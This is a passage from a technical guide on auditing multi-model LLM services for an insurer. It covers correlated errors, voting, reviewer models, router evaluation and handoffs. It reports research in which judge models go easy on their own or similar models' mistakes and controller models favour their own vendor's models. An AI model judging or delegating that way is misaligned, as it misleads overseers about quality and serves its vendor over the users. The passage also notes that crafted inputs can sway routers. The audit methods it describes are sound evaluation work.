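CAPA, Goel and colleagues' version of a chance-adjusted agreement score, is 0 when models agree as often as independent ones would and has a maximum of 1. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option, if the vendor discloses it. Goel and colleagues found that errors became more similar as models became more capable. CAPA's chance level assumes a mistaken model is equally likely to pick any wrong option, so if one wrong option is especially tempting, the models will score as similar for that reason alone.

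*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) corrects for wrong answers that attract many models. Tieman and Markou put questions from ten benchmarks to 38 models, five times each. For each of the 703 pairs, they divided the number of cases where both models gave the same wrong answer by the number where at least one was wrong. For A and B this would be 526 out of 1,474, or 36%, against 5.3% by chance, and the corrected score would be (0.357 − 0.053)/(1 − 0.053), or 0.32. When there are more than two possible answers, they use the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question match. This method counts a wrong answer that attracts nearly every model as expected, so a pair can get a low score and still make the shared errors that would lead a vote to the wrong answer.

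Tieman and Markou also tested whether an auditor could predict joint failure without any marked answers. They collected each model's responses to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much smaller two models' texts became when a program compressed them together rather than separately. A large reduction means that the texts share patterns. After adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning, pairs with fewer shared patterns tended to fail together less, with a rank correlation of −0.216. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks but clearly distinguishable from zero on only four. The average joint-failure score was 0.086 for the fifth of pairs whose texts differed most and 0.167 for the most similar fifth. The method could help an insurer shorten a long list of candidates without marking answers, but the relationship is too weak to replace a test on real claims.

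### Why pairs are not enough

The error correlation between each pair of models does not determine how often a majority vote of three will be wrong. Suppose models A, B and C are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims, and each pair is wrong together on 50. All three may be wrong on the same 50 claims, with each also wrong alone on another 50. The majority is then wrong on 50 claims. But A and B might instead share 50 errors, A and C a different 50, and B and C another 50, so that all three never err together. The pairwise correlations are the same, but the majority is now wrong on 150 claims, more than any single model.

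Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives the general proof and argues that buyers should measure how often every model in the pool is wrong at once. If all the models are wrong on the same 5% of requests, a vote or router that returns one of their answers can be right on at most 95%. In the second example above, this maximum was 100% but the vote still did badly, so the auditor needs both the all-wrong rate and the error rate of the voting rule.

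Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 were wrong on 17, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). That is about two and a half times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. On each of 79 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice options, at least one model chose the right answer. When Chen removed the options and asked for written answers, there were ten questions that no model answered correctly, so some of the multiple-choice successes were probably lucky guesses. An insurer that wants sound reasons as well as correct verdicts should therefore test both, because a model choosing between only two verdicts can easily be right by accident.

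### Weak voters and shared errors in a test of Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues tested 15 models in a field close to the insurer's, using 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help because the models fail together.

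The models' errors coincided and many of the models were weak, with accuracies down to 57.7% and an average of 74.6%. Either could have pulled the vote below the best model. A calculation from the published accuracies shows that if the 15 models had erred independently, a majority would have been right on about 98% of the questions. Weak models alone would therefore not have pulled the vote below the best model, and the gap of about 14 points between 98% and the actual 84.3% is due to shared errors.

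If the models had erred independently, the weak ones would have improved the vote, since the three strongest alone would have reached only about 96%. Weak models become harmful when they share errors, because many of them can then agree on a tempting wrong option and outvote the few models that answer correctly. Manrique and colleagues do not report a vote among only the strongest models, so how much harm the weak ones did in this benchmark is unknown. The vote did beat 11 of the 15 models, so a law firm that could not tell which model was best would have done better to trust the majority than to pick a model at random.

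Chen's experiments support the same conclusion. In votes among every possible trio from a pool of 15 models, the majority did worse on average than the trio's best member, by 10 percentage points on a hard benchmark and 2 on an easier mixture. Diversity seems to help a little when the models are about equally accurate. In that case, three different models beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. On mathematics, where the models' errors were more alike, the gain was smaller and could have been due to chance.

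Some of the shared failures in the Colombian test came from problems with the questions. All 15 models missed a question about a government resolution whose text they had not received, and another very hard question had an answer option that contradicted itself. The models' answers also did not group by vendor. Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is from the same vendor as Opus.

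### Evidence from multi-version software

Engineers faced the same problem before language models. In 1978 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program from the same specification and a vote decides between the outputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986. They had 27 programmers at two universities write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and ran every version on a million random inputs. The programmers had not communicated, but their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the failures were independent.

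Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already given a theoretical reason for joint failures in 1985, which Ghanem restates for AI systems. Some inputs are harder than others for every model. Suppose a tenth of claims are hard, and each model errs on 55% of the hard claims and 5% of the easy ones. Each model is then wrong on 10% of claims overall. Even if the models' errors are independent within each group, two models are both wrong on 0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05², or 3.25%, of claims. Multiplying their overall error rates gives only 1%. The difference is the covariance of the models' error rates across claims, which is positive whenever the same claims are hard for both models.

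The correlation between two models' errors can also be negative, as Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller pointed out in 1989. Suppose model A errs on 18% of motor claims and 2% of household claims, model B does the reverse, and the two types are equally common. Each model is wrong on 10% of claims overall. If their errors are independent within each type, both are wrong on only 0.36% of claims, compared with 1% if their errors were independent overall. This is the strongest theoretical argument for diversity, but it requires models that find different claims hard, which buying from different vendors does not guarantee.

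Two studies from 2026 repeated this kind of work with programs written by AI. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to coding agents that used 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed a screening test, and these ran on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Among pairs of failing programs from different agents, 55% failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65% of pairs from the same agent. Many of the shared failures came from one geometrical mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a given circle, the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

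Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million, from 387 for a single program to 131 across all 17,296 possible groups of three. No failures occurred in 68% of groups, compared with 56% of single programs (27 of 48). Ron and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the approach is useful. However, much of the improvement came from outvoting one program with 10,469 failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. A user who could identify one of the 27 programs that never failed would also not have needed a vote.

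Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, compared twelve models on 224 programming problems. They calculated how many failures two programs would share if they failed independently. For example, if one program fails 6 of 30 tests and another fails 5, the expected overlap is 6 × 5/30, or one failure. In about two-thirds of pairs, the overlap was significantly larger than expected, and it was larger still on extreme inputs such as the largest permitted values. A vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. When all five came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Giving the models different instructions made almost no difference.

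These results support mixing models, but a buyer may gain nothing over using the best model alone. The most accurate pair that Nogueira and colleagues tested reached a reliability of 0.97, while the best single model reached 0.98. Ron's group compared voting with an average program, and Nogueira's group also compared it with the best one, which explains most of the difference in their conclusions. Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs and found that different patterns of failure often had one underlying cause, so models can look more diverse in a test than they are. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different ways, mostly because they relied on overall totals and ignored how the values were arranged.

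The studies disagree about whether stronger models make more similar mistakes. Kim's and Goel's groups found that they do, while Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. Both results may be right, because the first two groups compared wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and Nogueira's group compared failed software tests. Faulty answer keys might also exaggerate the similarity of strong models, which would all be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. In the study of numerical estimates, though, removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect keys changed the average shared error by only about 5%. An insurer should not assume either pattern for its own claims.

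### Reviewers that share the author's errors

A reviewing model, such as the insurer's or Claude in Microsoft's Researcher, adds protection only if it can detect errors that the model it reviews cannot. A general test score does not measure this, because a reviewer may be good at finding other models' mistakes but poor at finding that model's.

Ghanem proposes dividing the share of the authoring model's errors that the reviewing model misses by the share it misses of errors from an independent source. Suppose the reviewer misses 30 of 100 wrong verdicts from model A, but only 15 of 100 that claims staff wrote for the test. The ratio is 2, so the reviewer is twice as likely to miss A's errors as the staff's. A ratio of 1 indicates independence. The errors written for the test need to be about as hard to spot as the real ones, or the ratio will measure the difference in difficulty.

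Experiments suggest that models are especially lenient towards their own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images without telling them which model had written each answer. The models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, even after adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, so hiding the writer's identity does not solve the problem. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found the same leniency between models of the same family. Reviewers from other families brought larger gains, but these shrank as the reviewer's answers became more similar to those of the model under review.

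The leniency also extends to models that merely resemble the judge. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key, and every judge gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled its own. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. A large Qwen model, for example, rated a small Qwen model above a Llama model that was ten percentage points more accurate. In the Colombian study, however, GPT-5.4 marked its own written answers more severely than those of most other models, when measured against human experts.

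An independent reviewer also has to be capable enough to find the author's errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested models as checkers of difficult mathematical solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly every solution correct, whichever model had written it, and could not find the errors of stronger models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was a much better checker but did worst on its own solutions. A cheap reviewer from another vendor could therefore be a poor purchase for the insurer, even if its errors were unrelated to the author's.

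*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) distinguishes three ways to check a model's work: the same model checks it in the same conversation, the same model checks it in a new conversation, or a different model checks it. The auditor can compare all three to find out whether a second vendor is worth paying for. If the same model catches as many errors in a new conversation as a different model does, the benefit comes from the fresh start and the insurer does not need another vendor.

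### Choosing a pool on the user's own tasks

The insurer can find out how often A, B and C will fail together on its own disputed claims by running candidate models on old claims, using the steps below. No published correlation can provide that figure.

1. Collect several hundred closed claims whose correct outcome an ombudsman, a court or experienced staff decided without seeing a model's answer. Recent claims are best, because the models are less likely to have met them in training. If all three models err together on 5% of claims, a sample of 300 will contain about 15 such cases, while at a rate of 0.1% it will usually contain none. Small samples can mislead, and Chen's finding of no joint failures in 130 questions was still compatible with a rate of almost 3%.

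2. Run every candidate on every claim several times, with the files and instructions it would receive in service, and keep each verdict and the reasons for it. Repeated runs separate a model's steady mistakes from its random ones. They also show what the insurer would gain from asking its best model three times, which is the cheapest alternative to a mixed pool.

3. For each possible pool, calculate the error rate of the actual voting rule, the rate at which all the models are wrong, and the error rate of the best member alone. Give wrongful refusals and wrongful payments separate weights if they do different amounts of harm. Pairwise correlations help to explain the results but should not decide them.

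4. Choose the pool with the lowest measured error for its cost, even if it leaves out one of the most accurate models. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that taking the most accurate models is the best policy if errors are independent. With correlated errors it can fail, and the paper gives an example in which a mixed group with an average accuracy of 72% answered a question that a group averaging 81%, nearly all GPT models, got wrong. If no pool clearly beats the best single model, the insurer should use that model.

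5. Confirm the choice on claims that played no part in it. Twelve candidates make 220 possible trios, and the one that looks best will owe some of its lead to luck.

6. Read every claim on which all the models failed. The cause may be a missing document, an ambiguous clause or a mistake in the recorded outcome, and a different model would fix none of these. Where the models have all misread the same clause, blaming any one of them is pointless, and the insurer can send claims that involve the clause to a person.

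7. Test the reviewing model separately, with real errors from the chosen pool and planted errors from staff.

8. Repeat the test whenever a model, prompt or voting rule changes, and check separately whether the models depend on the same host and could go offline together. While the service is running, have staff decide a random sample of unanimous claims before they see the verdict, since a check of split votes cannot find unanimous errors.

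## Testing whether routing decisions are good

Even a well-chosen pool gives poor results if the controller sends claims to the wrong models. This is hard to check because the log normally contains only the chosen model's result. If model A wrongly refuses a claim, an auditor can't see whether model B would have paid it, and so can't tell whether the controller chose badly or every model would have got the claim wrong. *VERIROUTER* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that the controller followed its stated rule, but such a proof doesn't show that the routing decision was good, because the rule itself may be bad.

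### How a log can make the better model look worse

Suppose the insurer's controller sorts 10,000 routine claims by difficulty and sends the 8,000 easy ones to A and the 2,000 hard ones to B. Staff later establish the correct decision on every claim and find that A was right on 90% of its claims and B on 75%. B's lower accuracy may be due to the difficulty of its claims rather than the quality of the model. The log contains no evidence of how A would have handled the hard claims or how B would have handled the easy ones.

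To find out, the insurer can have the controller send a random 5% of claims to the model it didn't choose. B then receives 400 easy claims and gets 92% of them right, while A receives 100 hard ones and gets 55% right. The swapped claims are a random sample, so they should resemble the rest of their group, and the insurer can use them to estimate how each model would do on all 10,000.

| Policy | Easy claims (80%) | Hard claims (20%) | All claims |
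|---|---|---|---|
| Routing rule (A for easy, B for hard) | 90% | 75% | 87% |
| Always A | 90% | 55% | 83% |
| Always B | 92% | 75% | 88.6% |

The last column weights each group by its size. For always using B, for example, it is 0.8 × 92% + 0.2 × 75%, or 88.6%. B did better than A on both kinds of claim and looked worse only because it was given harder claims. Even with the swaps, B was right on only 78% of all the claims it handled and A on 90%, so the auditor has to compare the models within each group.

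The insurer should not switch everything to B yet. The standard error of a success rate p measured on n claims is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 1.4 percentage points for B's 400 easy claims and 0.3 for the 7,600 that stayed with A. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 1.4 points. B's 2-point lead on easy claims therefore has a 95% interval from −0.7 to 4.7, so B may be no better than A on these claims. On hard claims B leads by 20 points with a standard error of about 5, so the controller was clearly right to keep those away from A. Swapping 800 easy claims instead of 400 would reduce B's standard error to about 1 point, but the test would still miss a true 2-point difference about half the time.

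### Inverse-propensity estimation

The calculation above works when the controller uses two groups and one swap rate. If the chance of each choice varies from request to request, the auditor can use the inverse-propensity estimate, which *Causal Judge Evaluation* traces back to a 1952 paper by Horvitz and Thompson. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes it as reweighting logged outcomes. To estimate how a different routing rule would have done, the auditor keeps the requests on which the controller happened to make the choice that the rule would have made, and divides each result by the probability of that choice:

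estimated value = (1/n) × sum of [result / probability of the logged choice]

Here n is the total number of requests, including those the auditor left out of the sum, and the result is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. To evaluate always using B, the auditor counts B's correct decisions in the log. There are 368 on easy claims, each of which had a 5% chance of going to B, and 1,425 on hard claims, each of which had a 95% chance. The sum is 368/0.05 + 1,425/0.95, or 8,860, and dividing by 10,000 gives 88.6% again. Each easy claim that reached B counts as 20 because it represents itself and 19 similar claims that did not.

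The estimate depends on two conditions. First, the controller must record the probability of each choice at the time, since an auditor can rarely reconstruct it after an update. Second, the controller must have had some chance of choosing each model that the new rule might choose for that kind of request. A controller that always picks the highest-scoring model breaks the second condition. If it scores model A at 0.7 and model B at 0.3, it picks A with probability 1 and B with probability 0, and no weighting can recover results that B never produced. Months of such logs contain less information about the alternatives than one week of logs with random swaps.

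Very small probabilities also make the estimate unstable. If B had a 0.1% chance of receiving a claim, that one claim would count as 1,000. Analysts often cap the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but biases it. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) used the logs of a working coaching system to evaluate alternative policies and capped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of cases. Only some users left ratings, so the researchers also had to model who would leave one. The insurer would have the same problem if it learned of mistakes only through complaints, since few policyholders complain about a payment they should not have received.

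### Swaps, replays and fixed test sets

An auditor can observe the alternatives in three ways.

| Method | Cost | Risk | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random swaps in the live service | Few extra calls, but many claims and checked outcomes | Some customers get the weaker model's decision | How each model does on real work, including tasks with many steps |
| Replaying old requests on every model | One call per model per request, plus checking | More vendors see customers' data | Which models would have been right on each single request |
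| Fixed test set | Low once somebody has built it | The questions may differ from the service's own, or the router may have trained on them | How routers compare, or how one router changes after an update |

In the insurer's swap test, A made about 20 more wrong decisions on the 100 hard claims than B would have. Staff could review swapped hard claims before any letter goes out, although that raises the cost.

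A replay avoids this harm because nobody acts on the extra answers. It is also more precise, since both models decide the same claims. If A and B are both wrong on the same 6% of easy claims, replaying 2,000 easy claims would measure B's 2-point lead with a standard error of about 0.5 points, which is small enough to establish the lead. *LLMRouter* says that evaluating a router takes much more work than evaluating a single model, partly because it requires every candidate's result on every query. The calls can be cheap. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, paid $2,772 to collect and mark about 161,500 answers from 13 leading models, or less than two cents each. Long claim files would cost more, and staff time to establish the right decisions would probably cost even more.

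Marking the answers with a language model saves staff time but can distort the comparison. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) found that model judges diverged systematically on knowledge questions and concluded that judges should not be the only source of "best model" labels where an answer key exists. One answer per model is also a noisy label. *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions* (2026) points out that a model's answer can change with the wording of the request and from one run to the next. A replay should therefore include several runs, as Sakana AI's training of Fugu did.

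Replaying old logs is unreliable when a task has many steps. An agent's action determines what it sees next, so replacing the model at one step changes the steps that follow. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured this with two small Qwen models working on software faults. Gonuguntla rebuilt the working environment partway through a run and let the other model continue, with the original model continuing as a control. When the other model took over early, its first action differed from the logged one in about three-quarters of runs, compared with 35% and 6% in the two control groups. Only 3% to 8% of the remaining logged steps were still valid. An evaluator that relied on the logs was wrong in all five cases where it predicted a success or a success occurred. That is a very small sample, and the models solved at most 3% of the tasks, but the invalid steps are a problem however capable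 the models are.

Reweighting does not easily fix such logs. Gonuguntla notes that the correction multiplies together one ratio per step, so over 50 steps a handful of runs can carry nearly all the weight. If the controller chose B with a 5% probability at each of ten steps, only about one run in ten trillion would use B throughout. The insurer can avoid this by choosing a model at random once per claim and keeping it for the whole task, but that will not test a rule that changes models midway.

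Fixed test sets let outsiders compare products. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built *RouterArena*, a public leaderboard that uses 8,400 questions from 44 subject categories. It measures accuracy, cost, delay, stability under rewording, and how often a router picks the cheapest model that answers correctly. Lu and colleagues run the chosen models themselves so that all routers are tested the same way. The leaderboard cannot calculate some of these measures if a router does not name the model it chose. GPT-5, whose internal router chooses only among OpenAI's models, has a score for accuracy and cost, but its other columns are blank.

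### Routers compared with simple baselines

In *LLMRouterBench*, the best routers improved on GPT-5, the best single model in the pool, by up to 4% in average accuracy, or matched it at 31.7% lower cost, but several routers did neither. OpenRouter's router was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, although it used its own pool of models, which the researchers could not change. In a separate test with 20 small models, the leading routers performed about as well as each other and as a rule that sends every question in a dataset to the model with the best average score on that dataset. These routers did poorly when few models could answer, and two of them chose a correct model less than a quarter of the time on 410 questions that at most three of the 20 models got right.

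A more demanding baseline chooses randomly between two good models, in a proportion that makes it cost the same as the router. In October 2026, Wang, White and colleagues used this baseline in *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* to test six commercial routers in 14 settings, with 800 questions covering coding, mathematics, office work and other tasks. No router beat a random choice between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5.

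| Router | Settings tested | Points below the random choice |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM Semantic Router | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nadir | 2 | 1.4 to 1.8 |
| OpenRouter | 6 | 2.0 to 8.8 |
| Microsoft Azure | 2 | 2.2 to 8.4 |
| Not Diamond | 2 | 4.1 to 8.8 |
| Orca | 1 | 10.5 |

The margins of error run from 1.1 to 2.8 points, and only vLLM's result is compatible with no shortfall. The routers' pools do not explain the results, since no router beat a random choice from its own pool. Much of the difference between the two studies is probably because Li's group trained most of its routers on questions from the same datasets as the test, while Wang's group tested most of the commercial products as a customer would find them. The vLLM router, which came closest to the baseline, was the only one fitted to Wang's training questions.

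The insurer's rule, which sends 20% of claims to B, does better by this standard. Sending a random 20% to B would get 84.1% of claims right (0.8 × 83% + 0.2 × 88.6%), so sorting claims by difficulty gains about 3 points. This assumes hard claims cost no more to process than easy ones. If they cost more, the same budget would cover more random calls to B, and the gain would be smaller.

Wang and colleagues found that commercial routers mostly failed to sort requests by difficulty. On a measure that is 1 when harder requests always go to stronger models and 0 when there is no relationship, no commercial router scored above 0.20. Many seemed to route by question type instead, sending nearly all questions of a given type to one model.

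They argue that the usual way of scoring routers encourages this. Developers generally reward accuracy for a given cost, and a strong model adds the most accuracy on moderately hard requests. A standard statistical formula gives the probability that a model of ability θ correctly answers a request of difficulty d as 1/(1 + e^−(θ − d)). A model of ability 2 therefore beats a model of ability 0 by 46 percentage points at difficulty 1 but by 4 at difficulty 5, where both usually fail. Short answers are also cheaper. Using the strong model for the fifth of questions with the shortest expected answers gave 59.5% accuracy, 1.6 points less than using it for the hardest fifth, and cost 1.5% as much.

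That trade-off might suit a company that answers trivia questions but not the insurer, because the insurer's longest and hardest files may involve the most money. The insurer should therefore report accuracy separately for hard claims. Still, better sorting may add little to overall accuracy. Wang and colleagues built a router that did send harder questions to the stronger model, but it failed to beat the random choice because two well-chosen models left little room for improvement.

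### Collapse onto the most expensive model

In *When LLM Routers Overpay*, Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) studied routers on RouterBench, a collection of stored answers from 11 models. As the researchers raised the permitted cost per request, several routers sent almost every request to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive model. A perfect router that broke ties in favour of the cheaper model would have used GPT-4 for less than 20% of requests.

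For 94.7% of the test questions, some models were equally good but differed in price. Lai and colleagues split each router's score for a model into its average over all requests and an adjustment for the particular request. For one common type of router, the full score was higher for the expensive model in 97.6% of choices between equally good models. The average alone was higher for the expensive model in 98.6% of these choices, and the adjustment alone in about half. If B's average score is 0.90 and A's is 0.87, and the adjustment rarely exceeds 0.01, B will win almost every claim, including the cracked windscreens that A would also get right. The pattern appeared even on questions from the routers' training data, so unfamiliar requests were not the main cause.

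Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in *RouterArena*. Most routers cost about as much as their strongest model and were about as accurate, but two, including vLLM's, saved roughly 35% while losing less than 2% in accuracy. To test for collapse, the insurer can raise the controller's cost setting in steps and record each model's share of the work. It can then use a replay to find the share of claims on which only the expensive model was right. If B's lead on easy claims turns out to be real and B costs little more than A, sending everything to B is the right choice, and the insurer should stop paying for a router.

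### Reworded and unfamiliar requests

A router should normally make the same choice for a policyholder who writes "water came through the ceiling" as for one who writes "the ceiling leaked". *RouterArena* tests this with paraphrases, synonyms, grammar changes and typos, and counts how often the router keeps its original choice. Lu and colleagues report that all the commercial routers they measured had low stability. In *When is Routing Meaningful?*, Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026) found that routers that looked up similar past requests became very unstable when the pool consisted of specialist models, though they were also most accurate with that pool. Routers that asked a language model to choose remained stable under all five kinds of change tested, including added irrelevant text.

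Stability should not be the only target, because a controller that sends everything to one model is perfectly stable. RouteLLM, which chooses between only two models, ranked first for stability in *RouterArena*. An auditor should also count how often the final decision changes, since switching models does no harm if both models would make the same decision. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) reports that people can also craft inputs to sway a router's choice.

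Routers may also choose poorly on kinds of requests they were not trained on. *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing* (2026) reports that simple routers can match complicated ones on familiar work, and examines why routers fail on task families they have never seen. *LLM Router* (2026) measured a mild version of this problem by training six routers on science and mathematics questions and testing them on the humanities and social sciences. Their accuracy was 0.4 to 5.7 percentage points lower than that of the same routers trained on the full range of subjects. GraphRouter lost the most. It had been the most accurate of the six on familiar subjects, at 91.3%, but fell to 85.6%, below three of the others.

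Many published evaluations would miss such a drop. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (2026) notes that many studies test routers only on the kind of data they trained on, and finds that more varied training data helps with unfamiliar subjects. If the insurer trains its own router, it can leave one type of claim, such as storm damage, out of the training data and then test the router on that type. If it buys a router, it may not know what the training data contained, so it should raise the rate of random swaps whenever a new type of claim appears.

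### Unequal treatment of user groups

Routers that estimate a request's difficulty from its length may treat people differently because of how they write. Koul (2026), in *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing*, compared 37,704 sentences by learners of English with corrected versions. A router based on length sent the learner's version to a weaker model than the corrected version in 1,272 cases and to a stronger one in 474. Learners often leave out small words such as articles, which makes a sentence shorter and apparently simpler. When a program converted 279 factual questions into Indian English, the router chose a weaker model 101 times and a stronger one 34 times. For African American English, the figures were 68 and 42.

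The differences are statistically clear, but the routing did not measurably reduce accuracy. When the router moved a question to a weaker model, answers in African American English were right 43.0% of the time, compared with 42.3% at the model level chosen for the standard version. In Indian English, the figures were 34.1% and 34.8%. The models had a larger effect. Claude Opus answered 60.2% of the standard questions correctly, but only 52.3% of those in African American English and 48.4% of those in Indian English, so a gap would have remained even if the router had treated every version equally.

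Koul's questions were short and similar in length, and the routers were simple and built for the study. The effect could reverse with other signals. When routing used one readability formula, learners' sentences went to stronger models about twice as often as to weaker ones, because errors and missing punctuation made the text look more complex. There seems to be no comparable public test of a commercial router, and insurance claims vary much more in length than Koul's questions. The insurer could run the test itself by having translators or customer-service staff rewrite old claims in the ways its policyholders write, then comparing the chosen model and the decision for each version.

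### Preference for familiar names and the controller's own vendor

When a language model acts as the controller, it may choose workers by reputation. *Cost-Aware Model Orchestration for LLM-based Systems* (2025) found that a language model usually picked the candidate with the most "likes" on Hugging Face. When the researchers removed the popularity figures, the language model chose one candidate 99.82% of the time on one task, apparently because of what it had learned about that candidate in training.

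A controller could also favour models from its own vendor. *DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let 11 models from seven vendors pass parts of a task to one another. The study compared the share of delegated work that stayed with the same vendor with the share expected by chance. For example, if a vendor has three of the 11 models, each of its models can choose from ten others, two of them from the same vendor, so the chance rate is 20%. GPT-5.5 chose other OpenAI models at 3.65 times the chance rate, though it made only 52 delegations. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which made 594 delegations each, chose their own vendors' models at about one and a half times the chance rate. Anthropic's models showed no preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose other Google models less often than chance.

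These ratios do not prove bias, since a vendor's other models may have been the best ones for the work. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) told GPT-5 to get the best results at the lowest cost on 300 hard questions, and GPT-5 called itself or GPT-5-mini 98% of the time. But Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, given the same choice, called GPT-5 73% of the time, even though the pool included two Qwen models. Some of GPT-5's preference may therefore have been for strong models. Evidence from programming is also mixed. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Google's services by 18.8 percentage points when it wrote code directly, while one of Amazon's models disfavoured Amazon's services by 13.8 points.

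Gao and colleagues also found that poor choices can go unnoticed in final results. When the controlling models could look up the others' measured skills, the share of delegations that went to the model with the best record rose from 14.2% to 29.5%, but average task quality barely changed. The models delegated less than once every two tasks on average, so better choices could have little effect on the outcome. Bad choices would matter more in a service that delegates every claim.

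The insurer can test for vendor preference by giving the controller the same claims twice, once with the models' real names and once with the names swapped. If the choices follow the names rather than the measured skills, the controller is biased. This test works only for controllers that read names. For a trained router, the auditor can take replayed claims on which models from different vendors were equally good and equally priced, and check whether the router chooses one vendor disproportionately often. Public evidence is scarcest for routers run by companies that sell their own models alongside their competitors', although these companies have the strongest commercial motive for bias. Outsiders cannot run either test on those routers unless the operator reveals which model the router chose.

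## Testing handoffs, fallbacks and model changes

Good models and good routing decisions can still lead to a wrong refusal if information is lost between the models. In the insurer's service, the controller writes a prompt for each voting model, fetches any records the models request, and passes the majority verdict to the reviewing model. Each of these handoffs can drop or change information, and the letter to the policyholder would look the same. An auditor can compare what each model needed with what it received, and can deliberately damage some handoffs to test whether the system detects the damage.

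### How often handoffs fail

Many researchers classify these failures with MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues built from 150 traces (step-by-step records of multi-agent systems running) and published in 2025. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports agreement of 0.88 between the expert annotators, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then labelled a larger collection, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) puts at 1,642 traces from seven software frameworks. The taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result.

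*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to newer agents that run diagnostic investigations. Misalignment between agents had a prevalence of 32.3%, but withheld information accounted for only 0.8% and ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%. Incorrect verification was more common, at 9.1%. Withheld information may be undercounted, because a missing statement is harder to spot in a trace than a wrong one.

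*AppSci-Bench* (2026) looked for missing information directly, in a system whose controller passes coding work to other agents. For each failure, the researchers checked whether the controller had the necessary detail and whether it ever sent that detail to the worker. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the controller had the detail and never passed it on. The true rate is probably higher, because the researchers blamed the worker if the detail arrived after it had written the code. In compliance reviews, the affected builds scored 0.18 on average and the others 0.44, although the affected builds may also have been harder.

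*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' argument that better models alone will not remove all these failures. Better models do seem to reduce them, since Gemini 3 Flash had consistently fewer than the other models in the diagnostic study. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists newer methods that try to identify the agent and the step responsible for a failure. One of them, AgenTracer, was trained partly on runs with inserted faults.

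### Context that the controller omits or distorts

In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) measured how delegation affects accuracy. They asked four models for sets of facts, such as the publication years of five books. In one arrangement, the model searched the web itself. In another, it acted as a controller and had to send each item to a separate copy of itself, which searched the web and returned only a final answer.

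Delegation did worse than a single model in 21 of 32 combinations of model, subject and period, and better in 10. On facts old enough for the models to have learned in training, both arrangements averaged 77%. On newer facts, the single model averaged 75% and the delegating arrangement 66%. GPT-5's score fell the most with delegation, from 89% to 35% on recent economic growth figures.

One cause was that controllers added details from memory. When asked about a 2026 novel called *The Night We Met*, GPT-5 sent the worker a request for the release year of a song with the same title. The worker returned 2015, which was correct for the song but wrong for the book. When GPT-5 had to delegate and specified whether a title was a book, a film or something else, it was right for 93% of older books but only 6% of new ones. The insurer's controller could make the same kind of mistake with a policy wording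 issued after its training.

Information also got lost when workers reported back to the controller. When a website blocked access to a page, the single model still answered 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% under forced delegation. The controller received only final answers, so it could send another worker to the same blocked page. Some controllers also overruled correct answers. One rejected a worker's correct date of 2016 for a novel because it had the date as 2022 from its training. Telling workers to report failed searches helped only a little. The controller and the workers were always the same model, so these losses come from dividing the work, and mixing vendors may add others.

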